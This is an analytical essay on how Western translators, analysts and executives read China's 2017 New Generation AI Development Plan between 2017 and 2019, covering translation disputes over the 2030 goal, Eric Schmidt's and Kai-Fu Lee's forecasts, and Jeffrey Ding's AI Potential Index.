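# Early Western interpretations of China's AI ambitions, 2017 to 2019

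## China's 2017 AI plan and its English translations

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released a national plan for artificial intelligence (AI) with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. English writers usually call it the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, or AIDP. Through the end of 2019, translators, think-tank analysts, technology executives and officials in the West disagreed about what it meant. Some concluded that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, while others thought it was well behind. Some wrote of an arms race, and critics replied that this description was wrong and dangerous. Anyone who did not read Chinese had to rely on translations and press reports, which differed in places by a single adjective or article that changed how ambitious the plan's goals seemed.

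The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan in a notice to officials, *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), ordering every provincial government and central ministry to carry it out. The notice is dated 8 July, twelve days before its release. *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2020), an entry on the legal reference site China Justice Observer, classifies it as government policy, so it is a set of instructions and not a statute.

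The plan lists eight fields of basic theory for research and eight of "common" technology that many industries could share. It then goes through the economy roughly sector by sector, calling for smart orchards and fish farms, crewless ships, systems to help courts analyze cases, and companionship assistants for old people. One chapter deals with sharing AI between civilian and military bodies. Others cover infrastructure, funding, training, law and ethics, but the plan gives no total for state spending.

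### Earlier plans and AlphaGo

Chinese AI policy began before 2017. *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He, 2017), a brief that the Wilson Center in Washington published the month before the plan came out, traced significant state support back to February 2006. That month, the State Council listed smart sensors, smart robots and virtual reality among the "frontier technologies" in a fifteen-year science plan. A plan for smart manufacturing followed in 2012 and one for robotics in April 2016.

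The 2017 plan's closest predecessor was a three-year AI plan that four central agencies issued in May 2016. It built on "Internet+", a campaign that the State Council had launched in 2015 to spread online technology through older industries. According to *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the agencies wanted China to have technology and industry at overall parity with the rest of the world by 2018, along with several world-leading companies and a market for AI applications on the order of 100 billion renminbi (RMB, the Chinese currency, also called yuan). The 2017 plan set much the same goal of parity for 2020. Its first step was less of a new challenge to the United States than it looked from abroad, because it gave Chinese industry two more years to do what ministries had already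 told it to do.

The label "AI 2.0" is older than China's 2017 AI plan. It was among the priorities of the five-year science and technology program that began in 2016, and in February 2017 the government made it a megaproject, one of several large state research programs planned out to 2030. The plan's drafters built on this with a scheme they called "1+N", where "1" is a single major project for basic theory and shared technology, and "N" stands for existing programs, in fields from brain science to farm machinery, that would now include AI. In March 2017 the premier's annual government work report mentioned AI for the first time, and Wan Gang, the minister of science and technology, announced that a national AI plan would come soon.

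Foreign governments' AI policies were another motive for the plan. Its opening pages say that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security and were rushing to issue plans for it. The passage names no country, but the White House had published a report on the future of AI and a federal research strategy in October 2016.

Western journalists told a more dramatic story. AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top player. Two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI policy told the *New York Times* that the games had spurred politicians to invest in the technology, according to an August 2017 article on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2017).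 Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) credited the same newspaper with the phrase "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into a national effort in science. Axios added that Beijing had blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat.

Kai-Fu Lee, who ran a venture-capital fund in Beijing's technology district, also used the phrase "Sputnik moment". On the Asia Society's website, he recalled the Ke Jie match and described AlphaGo's victories as both a challenge and an inspiration to the people around him. Newsweek (2019) retold this as a space race. The Council on Foreign Relations placed the Sputnik moment at the earlier match against Lee Sedol, which many of China's leading computer scientists had attended. Harvard's Belfer Center, drawing on Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, focused on President Xi Jinping, who it said reacted to the Go champion's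 defeat by declaring that China had to lead in AI and setting the targets.

Ke Jie's loss to AlphaGo in May 2017 cannot have prompted the plan, because Wan had promised it two months earlier. AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol is a better candidate, and the professors were in a position to know how politicians reacted to it. But a good deal of the 2017 plan continues the documents of 2006, 2012 and 2015, which all predate that match. The testimony supports the claim that AlphaGo made AI a higher priority for Chinese leaders, which seems quite likely to be true, but not the larger claim that China's AI policy began with AlphaGo.

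### Three steps to 2030

The State Council set its goals in three steps, each with an aim for the technology and a numerical target for the industry. The quotations below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the most cited English version. DigiChina is a translation and analysis project that began at the think tank New America and is now at Stanford University.

| By | Aim for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
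|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and application "in step with globally advanced levels" | More than 150 billion RMB | More than 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; "some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level | More than 400 billion RMB | More than 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and application at "world-leading levels"; China as "the world's primary AI innovation center" | More than 1 trillion RMB | More than 10 trillion RMB |

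"Core AI industry" means, roughly, the firms whose main product is AI. The related industries are those that AI is expected to stimulate. The drafters did not define either group precisely. The figures refer to company output, not public spending. The 2030 figure for the core industry, one trillion yuan, was about $148 billion at the exchange rate used in the State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), an English summary posted the day the plan was released.

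The money targets require the core industry to grow by about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and by about 20 percent a year after that. This pace is fast but plausible for a young industry, and China could meet all three targets and still come second to the United States. Only the plan's aims for the technology concern rank, and the drafters did not explain how anyone would establish that Chinese AI theory was "world-leading", or who would judge. Western readers argued almost entirely about these aims, not about the money targets, which a statistician could check.

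In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology filled in the detail for the first step with an action plan for 2018 to 2020, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) put into English the following month. By 2020 the ministry wanted face recognition in busy scenes to detect more than 97 percent of faces and identify more than 90 percent correctly. It asked for 96 percent average accuracy in recognizing spoken Chinese, and more than 85 percent in translating between Chinese and English. Chips for running neural networks in data centers were to reach 128 trillion operations a second, with more than a trillion for each watt of power. Smart televisions were to make up more than 90 percent of the television market. These product specifications, written for an industry trying to catch up and sell things, give a better idea of what Chinese officials expected in the near term than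 the sentence about 2030 does.

### The weaknesses the drafters listed

The plan assessed China's position in AI before setting out its goals. Among China's strengths, it listed ranking second in the world in scientific papers and patents, and it claimed a world lead in speech and image recognition. It described large stores of data, heavy demand for applications and an open market as China's particular advantages.

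The plan then listed China's weaknesses. China was still behind the developed countries overall and lacked major original results. Its research institutes and companies had no supply chains or partner networks with international influence, and its top AI talent fell far short of demand. Infrastructure, regulation and technical standards all needed work. USITO's *State Council Releases AI Development Plan*, a summary by an office that represents American technology companies in China, presented the whole plan as a response to such weaknesses, including those in core algorithms and high-end semiconductors.

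The English translations of this passage differ from the Chinese in opposite directions. The original makes two separate statements: China lacks major original results, and the gap is *fairly large* (差距较大) in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment, high-end chips, materials, components and software. DigiChina's translation merges them, saying that China lacks major original results *in* those areas, and omits the phrase about a fairly large gap. The other full translation, from the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, keeps the phrase but renders it as "huge gaps".

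The difference is small on the page, but it falls on a point that later divided Western readers. Someone looking for evidence that Beijing knew it was behind would find less of it in the most cited English text than the Chinese contains. (DigiChina's translators plainly understood the passage. In the commentary they published with the translation, two of them wrote that China remained far behind world leaders in key hardware such as chips for machine learning.)

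### How the plan reached English readers

The first English accounts came from the Chinese government and its press. The State Council published its summary on the evening of 20 July, less than an hour after *China Daily*, a state newspaper in English, published *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (Zhang, 2017). A second *China Daily* report two days later, also by Zhang (2017), called the plan China's first comprehensive guideline on AI and was mostly about international cooperation. In it, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, invited Google and Amazon to open research centers in China.

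American coverage had a different tone from the start. On 23 July Axios published an item headlined "China declares AI war with U.S." and reported that China would catch up with the United States in AI research by 2020. The plan's first step refers to advanced world levels and does not single out the United States.

DigiChina published its translation on 1 August. The translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military. *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a three-part commentary published with the translation, warned in its first part against reading the plan as a bid for world domination. The translators first called the document the "Next Generation" plan. In October 2018 Webster changed this to "New Generation",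 which is closer to the Chinese, and made no other changes.

The second full version, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), was translated by Flora Sapio, a scholar at the foundation, with Weiming Chen, a research assistant, and Adrian Lo, an intern. It is rougher than the first. It translates the Communist Party's "two centenary goals", which refer to the hundredth anniversaries of the party and of the People's Republic, as "two hundred years" goals. In one sentence it translates 智能化 as "automation", where DigiChina uses the ugly but exact "intelligentization", the step after digitization, in which AI is built into industry, government or warfare. English readers of the foundation's version would therefore miss a word that analysts of China's armed forces came to treat as important.

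DigiChina's translation also had faults. Within days of its release, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who reads Chinese, posted a comment under fortyeridania's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), on the discussion site LessWrong, complaining of "errors and awkwardness" and retranslating the passage on AI safety. Institutions still adopted this version, and the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reissued it in the series *In Their Own Words*.

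### "Primary", "premier" or "major"

The plan's most widely repeated phrase is its last goal for 2030, 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心. Word by word, this is "become" (成为), "world" (世界), "main" or "major" (主要), "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) and "innovation center" (创新中心). At least six English versions of the phrase appeared in 2017.

| Source | Date in 2017 | Wording for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 20 July | "an innovation center of artificial intelligence" |
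| China's State Council, English summary | 20 July | "a global innovation center in this field" |
| Axios | 23 July | "the world's premier artificial intelligence innovation center" |
| DigiChina, translation | 1 August | "the world's primary AI innovation center" |
| Creemers and colleagues, Kania's part | 1 August | a "premier innovation center" |
| Foundation for Law and International Affairs | undetermined month | "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" |

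The translations differ because Chinese has no articles and its nouns do not normally mark the plural. A translator cannot tell from the phrase whether to write "the center", "a center" or "one of the centers", but has to choose one in English. "The world's primary center", of which there can be only one, is a very different ambition from "a major world center".

The adjective 主要 can mean "main", which picks out the chief item, or "major", which can apply to several things at once, so it does not settle whether the 2030 goal claims first place. The plan uses it in both senses. In the goals for 2025, AI is to become the 主要 force behind industrial upgrading, which both teams of translators rendered as "the main driving force". The opening pages refer to 世界主要发达国家, which both teams translated in the plural as "the world's major developed countries". The 2030 goal begins with the same four characters,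 世界主要, so the translators could have written "one of the world's major AI innovation centers" and been consistent with their own practice. If the drafters had wanted to claim first place beyond doubt, they could have used a plainer word, such as 首要, "foremost".

The government's own English wording supports the same reading, since both the State Council's summary and *China Daily* used "a" or "an". The summary came out before there was any foreign reaction to soothe, and it states openly that AI should serve military command, equipment and drills. Both facts make it less likely, though still possible, that officials toned the goal down for foreigners. However, the summary leaves out 主要 altogether, so it is weak evidence for what the drafters meant by the word.

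Both full translations omit a second word from the same sentence, 总体 ("overall" or "on the whole"), which qualifies the goal of reaching world-leading levels in theory, technology and application. China Justice Observer's short summary translates it as "generally". The plan aims for China to be level with the advanced countries in 2020, ahead in some areas (部分) in 2025, and ahead on the whole in 2030. Without 总体, the 2030 goal reads as a lead in everything.

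The plan is ambitious however one translates 主要. Its goal of an overall lead in theory, technology and application means being first, or close to it. The drafters also wrote of gaining a first-mover advantage and occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology, phrases that are as competitive in Chinese as in English. A reader can conclude from the grammar only that the State Council did not clearly announce an intention for China to become the single center of world AI, although the translation "primary" implies that it did.

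Writers who quoted the plan mostly used DigiChina's wording. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay from New America, DigiChina's home institution, repeated "world's primary AI innovation center" and called the goal attention-grabbing. Writers who paraphrased tended to drop the innovation center and keep the idea of leading. Quartz wrote that China intended to become the world's AI leader, and a 2018 press article on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2018) used the phrase "a world leader". Newsweek wrote that China wanted to be the center of the AI universe. Global Trade Alert (2017), a database of trade measures, recorded the goal as "unquestioned world leader", although no word for "unquestioned" appears in the Chinese sentence or in either full translation.

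The order of events suggests that DigiChina's choice of "primary" did not cause the alarm that followed. Axios had written of an "AI war" and a "premier" center nine days before DigiChina published anything, so a strong rendering was already in circulation. The foundation's milder adjective did not prevent strong paraphrases either. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of AI policy around the world, cites the foundation's translation as its source for the plan but gives China's aim as "becoming the world leader in AI innovation".

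## The view that China would soon overtake the United States

On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, summed up China's AI plan at a conference in Washington. He said the plan was for China to catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate by 2030. At least one outlet misreported these dates as his own forecast. Schmidt also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outsiders who advise the Pentagon, so his words carried weight with officials.

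### Schmidt's three sentences

CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), provides the context. Schmidt told the audience that he had read China's strategy and found it "pretty simple". He gave the three dates, then asked people to stop for a second and take in that the Chinese government had said this. A comparison with DigiChina's translation shows that he was paraphrasing rather freely.

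| By | The plan's aim, in short | Schmidt's version |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the advanced countries | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and application | "they will dominate the industries of AI" |

Schmidt's 2020 line is a fair summary if "advanced" is measured against the United States. For 2025 he dropped the word "some", which turned a lead in certain fields into a general one. For 2030 the State Council did want the AI industry's competitiveness to reach a world-leading level, but "dominate" overstates this, since a leading industry can still have strong rivals. Schmidt also presented goals that the State Council had set for its own officials as predictions about what would happen to "us".

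Schmidt gave his own forecast later in the session, when someone asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue over that period while China caught up "extremely quickly", so that the two countries would "possibly" be at the same level around 2022, two years later than in his paraphrase of the plan. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then, and he gave no date for a Chinese lead.

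The two statements are consistent if the first is read as a summary of someone else's intentions. Still, Schmidt wanted his listeners to take those intentions seriously. He told them they would be crazy to treat the Chinese as "second class citizens", and he mentioned that Chinese programmers won many of the top places in coding contests. He also recalled that China's leading computer scientists had all come to watch AlphaGo play Ke Jie that spring. This is weak evidence for parity in five years. He used it to argue that the US government should write a national AI strategy, fund more basic research and admit more foreign scientists, including Iranians, whom he said he wanted working for Google.

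A State Department official in the audience, not Schmidt, brought up the phrase "arms race". The official also told Schmidt that he had said China would be ahead by 2020. Schmidt had not said this, even in his paraphrase, but he did not correct the date. He objected to the phrase instead, replying that China's progress concerned him but that this did not necessarily make it an arms race.

### How the remarks spread

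The title of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* presented the second date in China's plan as Schmidt's own prediction. The article did report that he disliked the term "arms race". In Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now*, Schmidt expects China to catch up in about five years and "pass us" extremely quickly, but in the transcript he said only that China would catch up extremely quickly. The Washington Examiner used the headline "Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence". Schmidt's sentence about dominance referred to industries, and he had mentioned military uses separately, alongside commercial ones. He was not speaking for Google or describing a plan of China's armed forces.

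Robert Work, who had been deputy defense secretary until that summer, made the comparison that lasted longest, to Sputnik. Schmidt had already mentioned Sputnik on stage, along with the interstate highways, as examples of the American government rising to a challenge. Work told Breaking Defense that the speech reminded him of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations and promising to bury the West. He wanted the top of the federal government to respond as it had to the Soviet satellite. Among other things, he proposed paying for the education of promising AI students, who would in return join a reserve corps and could otherwise work wherever they liked.

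The headline about a Sputnik moment happening "now" does not quite match what Work said. Reporters asked him whether the country would make such an effort without a Sputnik-like shock, and he answered that if it waited for one it would be "too far behind". He was calling for the effort because the shock had not come. He also reversed the phrase, perhaps unintentionally, since CNAS's *China and the US are battling* (2017) had applied it three months earlier to China's reaction to AlphaGo. The American version stuck, and *'We are being outspent. We are being outpaced'* (Scola and Savage, 2019) still opened with it in Politico in July 2019.

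Work also told Breaking Defense that the Chinese themselves estimated that AI could boost their economic growth by 26 percent by 2030, which he called "quite stunning". The number came from PwC, an international consultancy, which estimated that AI would make China's GDP 26 percent higher in 2030 and North America's 14.5 percent higher. PwC launched the study at a World Economic Forum meeting in the Chinese city of Dalian in June 2017, as Meng reported in the *South China Morning Post*, and the location may explain Work's mistake. The mistake matters because a consultancy's projection is not evidence of what Beijing believed. The projection also does not show which country would lead in AI, because it estimates how much an economy gains from using AI, and a country could gain a great deal from technology it bought from abroad.

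Some of those who raised the alarm had an interest in doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a later history of the idea, describes a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS likened the technological contest to the space race, or rated it higher. Schmidt ran a company that stood to benefit from more research funding and visas. These interests are a reason to look for the arguments behind the predicted dates, and several people gave them.

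### America's own plan

Two months before Schmidt spoke, Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, and Elsa Kania, one of DigiChina's translators, had made a case based on what the two governments were doing. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), their article for *Foreign Policy*, compared the Chinese plan with three reports on AI that the Obama administration had published in late 2016. Both governments wanted more long-term research money, closer work between companies and the state, a supply of trained people, and measures against the risks and job losses that AI might bring. Specific recommendations were also similar, and Allen and Kania wrote that a reader could be forgiven for thinking the Chinese drafters had the White House reports on their desks.

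They also argued that carrying out AI policies matters more than having original ones. The Trump administration's budget would have cut funding for AI research at the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science, by 10 percent to $175 million. More than 70 of about 100 posts in the White House science office were vacant. Treasury Secretary Steve Mnuchin had said that the effect of AI on jobs was "not even on our radar screen". Beijing, by contrast, had announced a fund of one trillion RMB for semiconductors in 2014 and had made a third of it available by 2017.

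Allen and Kania did not think China was ahead. They wrote that America's AI workforce was far larger and more experienced than China's, and that half of the ten biggest employers of AI talent in China were American. They cited competition results as evidence that China could close the gap. Nearly all the top teams in that year's ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition contest, were Chinese, and the Chinese company iFlytek ranked second on a Stanford test of reading comprehension.

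The *New York Times* article *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* made the same comparison, calling the plan "remarkably similar" to the Obama reports and also a "direct challenge" to America's lead. These two descriptions are in tension. If the Chinese plan was largely the American one, it was ordinary policy for a large country that took AI seriously, and the cause for alarm was that Washington had stopped following its own advice. I think this is the most persuasive version of the early alarm, because it doesn't depend on a particular interpretation of the Chinese text.

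### Lee's argument from implementation

Kai-Fu Lee based his argument on the technology itself. He trained as an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon, worked for Apple and Microsoft, and ran Google's business in China until 2009. By the time he published *AI Superpowers* in September 2018, his venture-capital firm, Sinovation Ventures, was investing more in AI than in any other field, with nearly all of that money going to China.

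Lee began with deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo. A deep-learning system takes a large amount of data from one domain, such as past loans, and adjusts a many-layered network until it predicts something its owner cares about, such as who will default. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee called deep learning the only real breakthrough in the field's sixty-two years and said he saw no sign of another. In *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from his book, Lee (2018) concluded that AI had passed from an era of discovery to one of implementation. He compared it to the period when people already had electricity and were working out how to use it to light rooms, cook food and power trains.

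In *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, a review of the book, Chandler (2018) wrote that the age of discovery had needed geniuses, but implementation needed only competent engineers. Lee told the Council that Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one among the world's top thousand or so experts, but that China would have more than the United States among the next hundred thousand, and a lot more among a million "mini-experts". These round numbers are an investor's guesses, but the pattern is plausible because China has four times the population of the United States and a great many engineering students.

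The argument rested mainly on data. Lee said that a company that wants better AI should collect more data before it hires three brilliant scientists. He supposed that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as an American one, and that each user produced three to four times as much data, because people in China paid, shopped, ordered food and rented bicycles by phone. He multiplied the two to get a tenfold advantage in data. He added that Americans worried more about privacy, although Chinese consumers were starting to ask for it too.

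Lee's own account of deep learning limits how much the tenfold figure supports his conclusion. The systems he described work in one domain at a time, so ten times as many takeout orders improve takeout recommendations but don't help a system read X-rays. He also said that each additional loan lowers a lender's default rate only "a tiny little bit". His conclusion holds best for consumer services, where Chinese firms had more users, and it applies to AI as a whole only if those services make up much of what matters in AI.

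Lee's next ingredient was entrepreneurs. He described Chinese founders as gladiators who had started by copying American products and learned, under brutal competition, to build better ones. In The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018), he cites working days from nine to nine, six or seven days a week. The last ingredient was government support, which he thought worked mainly by setting a tone. He said banks became more willing to buy AI software after the 2017 plan came out, and companies his firm had funded sold more of it.

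Lee agreed that the United States still did the best research, and put its lead in fundamental research at ten years or more. But according to *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018), he told an audience in Shanghai that AI researchers published their work openly, so the lead gave American companies little advantage over Chinese ones that could read the same papers. His argument fails without this point, which summaries often omit.

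Lee's dates varied with the audience. In the passage of his book that the Asia Society reprinted, he called AI China's best chance to catch up with and "possibly surpass" the United States. Chandler took the book to mean within a decade. The Register and Xing both reported five years, and Xing specified that the lead would be slight. At New York University, Lee spoke of as few as two years for business AI, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*. The dates differed partly because he was measuring different things. He told the Council that China had arguably already overtaken the United States in making money from AI, but that its technology was "still substantially behind".

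He was more careful than the headlines in other ways. The premise that no second deep learning was coming "may very well be wrong", he told the Council, and in that case the United States would probably lead again. He also wanted to avoid Cold War metaphors, and said that AI was more like electricity than like a nuclear weapon. (By October 2025 he expected China to dominate consumer AI and robotics and the United States to keep its lead in research and business AI, VentureBeat reported.)

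### Allison's indicators

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on wars between rising and ruling powers, adopted Lee's reasoning and added statistics. In *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest in late 2019, he called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" and compared the two countries under six headings, from consumer products to national attitudes.

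Some of his indicators bear directly on AI. Chinese teams took the top five places in an international face-recognition competition in 2018, and Chinese startups received half of the venture capital invested in AI that year, while American startups received 40 percent. China was graduating 185,000 computer scientists a year and the United States 65,000. Other indicators concern something other than AI. WeChat Pay's 900 million Chinese users and Apple Pay's 22 million American users mostly reflect how people pay for everyday purchases, and Huawei's share of the market for 5G equipment concerns telephone networks.

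Allison's figures on research came from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit in Seattle. According to MIT Technology Review, earlier studies had counted papers, while the institute was trying to judge their quality. The institute projected that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited 50 percent of AI papers in 2019, the top 10 percent in 2020, and the top 1 percent by 2025. Allison acknowledged that China remained behind in breakthrough papers and that patent counts should be treated with caution.

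He thought China would have the advantage if the next decade was one of implementation, because it had the data and the people to clean it. The United States, which could recruit from the whole world, would have the advantage if the big advances came from leaps like deep learning. He thought it most likely that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years and that China would then catch up and quickly pass it, unless Americans made a national effort. He believed they could make that effort and win.

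The 2019 version of the essay carried Allison's name alone, as did *The Clash of AI Superpowers*, apparently its print version, in the January 2020 issue. Allison wrote that he had worked on it for a year with a prominent technology leader, whom he thanked at the end without naming. In August 2020 the Belfer Center published nearly the same text as *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, with Schmidt as co-author and the same year of collaboration described in the opening lines. The unnamed leader was almost certainly Schmidt. If so, the 2019 version quoted Schmidt as an outside authority and offered advice to a national commission on AI that he chaired, and readers had no way of knowing that he had helped write it. Allison and Schmidt may therefore not be independent examples of experts who held this view in 2019.

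In November 2017 Schmidt had given the United States five years before China caught up. Allison gave it another five in late 2019, and the 2020 version repeated his sentence unchanged, so the expected date of parity moved from about 2022 to about 2025 in under three years. The paraphrase of China's plan hardly changed, and the 2020 version still says that Xi set China on a path to "dominance" by 2030, though a footnote gives the plan's milder wording about "some AI fields" and a "primary" center.

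### What the view depends on

Lee and Allison both said they were betting against another breakthrough. The bet is a little safer than it sounds, because a discovery made in California would not set China back much if its inventors published it and Chinese engineers could copy it within months. But the argument fails if a breakthrough stays secret, or if Chinese companies understand it but lack the means to reproduce it.

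The view also rested on a premise about computing power, which got much less attention. Lee mentioned in his *Fortune* essay that deep learning needs vast amounts of computing power, but he left it out of his comparison of the two countries. Allison wrote that in AI "brainpower matters more than computing power", and a few paragraphs later expected the United States to lead in advanced semiconductors for another decade. Those two statements are easy to reconcile only as long as chips are plentiful and anyone can buy them. The State Council had been more cautious, listing high-end chips among China's weaknesses.

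The view also depends on treating success in applications as a good measure of general strength in AI. That was reasonable for Lee, who was asking where the profits would go. Schmidt's audience at a national security conference was presumably more interested in who would build the most capable systems, and success in applications is a weaker guide to that.

Nearly all these forecasts were conditional on American policy staying the same. Schmidt, Work, Allen, Kania and Allison were trying to change that policy, and Allison qualified his prediction with "on the current trajectory". Such warnings are hard to judge afterwards, because if China did not overtake the United States, the forecasters could have misjudged China or the US government could have acted on their warnings.

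## The view that China was still well behind

The idea that China's data would outweigh its weaknesses in chips and research predated Kai-Fu Lee's book. Qi Lu, chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, called data the "primary means of production" for AI and thought China was best placed to use it. Jeffrey Ding (2018) quantified this idea in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published that March, and concluded that China's overall capability in AI was about half of America's. Ding was a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute who worked from his own translations of Chinese policy texts. More than a year later, Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, still contrasted Ding's view with "conventional wisdom".

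Ding replied to four claims that he called myths:

- *The 2017 plan was the start of China's AI planning.* Companies and local governments were already at work, and the plan took important elements from older science programs.
- *China's approach is top-down and monolithic.* Ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests.
- *China is winning the AI arms race.* China had about half of America's capability, and might define "winning" differently.
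- *Hardly anyone in China discusses AI ethics and safety.* A discussion was emerging, for example in a new book from the research institute of the internet company Tencent.

He also showed how small China's AI industry was. A Chinese market-research firm put the industry's output at 10 billion RMB in 2016 and expected about 15 billion in 2017. If the State Council was working from similar figures, its target of 150 billion for 2020 required the industry to more than double every year for three years.

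### The AI Potential Index

Ding divided AI development into four "drivers": hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, he looked for measures available for both countries and expressed them as shares of the world total. A country that controlled all of AI would score 100.

| Driver | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor market, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
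| Hardware | Money raised by makers of FPGAs (reprogrammable chips) | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| Research | Presentations at AAAI, a major AI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commerce | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| Commerce | Investment in AI companies, 2012 to 2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| Commerce | Equity funding of AI startups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |

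He averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight:

China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33

The United States led by about eight to one in hardware and a little over two to one in research. China led only in data, by nearly four to one. Data has a single measure, the number of mobile users, which therefore determines a quarter of the final score. Each of the three commercial measures determines a twelfth.

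Ding also reported evidence that he left out of the sum, and most of it favored the United States too. Four of the top ten American chip companies specialized in graphics processors (GPUs), which he considered the best chips for training AI, and none of the top ten Chinese companies did. American companies made 66 of the 79 acquisitions of AI firms between 2012 and July 2017, and Chinese companies made three. About half of AI researchers in the United States had more than ten years' experience, compared with a quarter in China. In China's favor, he wrote that its researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world, the ability Lee's argument relied on.

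### Changing the weights

Equal weights are a choice, and Ding cited a survey in which AI experts disagreed widely about which inputs matter most. He therefore asked how important data would have to be for Lu to be right. Suppose that data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers. The other three add up to 48.5 for China and 124.6 for the United States, so the two countries draw level when

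48.5 + 20*w* = 124.6 + 5.5*w*

This gives *w* = 76.1 / 14.5, or about 5.2. Ding instead multiplied the data driver by a factor *x*, divided the other drivers by *x*, and found parity at *x* = 2.29. The relative weight of data is then *x* squared, also about 5.2, which he reported as "over four times".

A weight of five is high, because it makes data count for more than chips, research and the commercial sector put together. Lee later estimated that China had a tenfold advantage in data. If the American share stays at 5.5 percent and China's rises to 55 percent to match that estimate, China scores 26 with equal weights, still well short of the American score of 33.

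Other weights make China's position worse. If hardware counts double, the sums become

China: (2 × 5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 5 = 15

United States: (2 × 46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 5 = 35

and the American score goes from a little under twice China's to well over twice. People who thought chips would be the scarce input therefore had reason to put China further behind than Ding did.

### How good the measures were

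The chip shares come from the International Trade Administration's *2016 Top Markets Report Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2016), a US government guide for exporters. Its chart is labeled "production", but it gives Taiwan, home of the world's largest contract chipmaker, only 6 percent. The guide elsewhere describes the American 50 percent as the share of US-based companies in the world market, and VerWey (2018), in *Global Value Chains*, gives nearly the same share "in terms of sales". Ding's figure therefore measures sales by companies' home country, so chips that an American company had made in Taiwan count as American. This hides a weakness in the US position, but that weakness hardly helps China, which was trying to catch up in both design and manufacturing.

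The other half of the hardware score is based on money raised by four FPGA companies, two in each country, and leaves out GPUs. Ding also excluded supercomputers, where China was nearly level with the United States, because he considered their link to AI progress speculative.

Mobile users are the weakest measure. Ding used them as a substitute for data because he had found forecasts of China's share of the world's data but no matching figures for the United States. The figure of 416.7 million American users exceeds the country's population, so it must count subscriptions. The measure also ignores what people do with their phones, and it leaves out data from offices, hospitals and factories and data that American companies collect from users abroad. China's 20 percent share of mobile users happens to equal the share of the world's data that the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences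 expected it to hold by 2020. The American figure of 5.5 percent is probably much too low as an estimate of its share of data, so a better measure would most likely have put China further behind.

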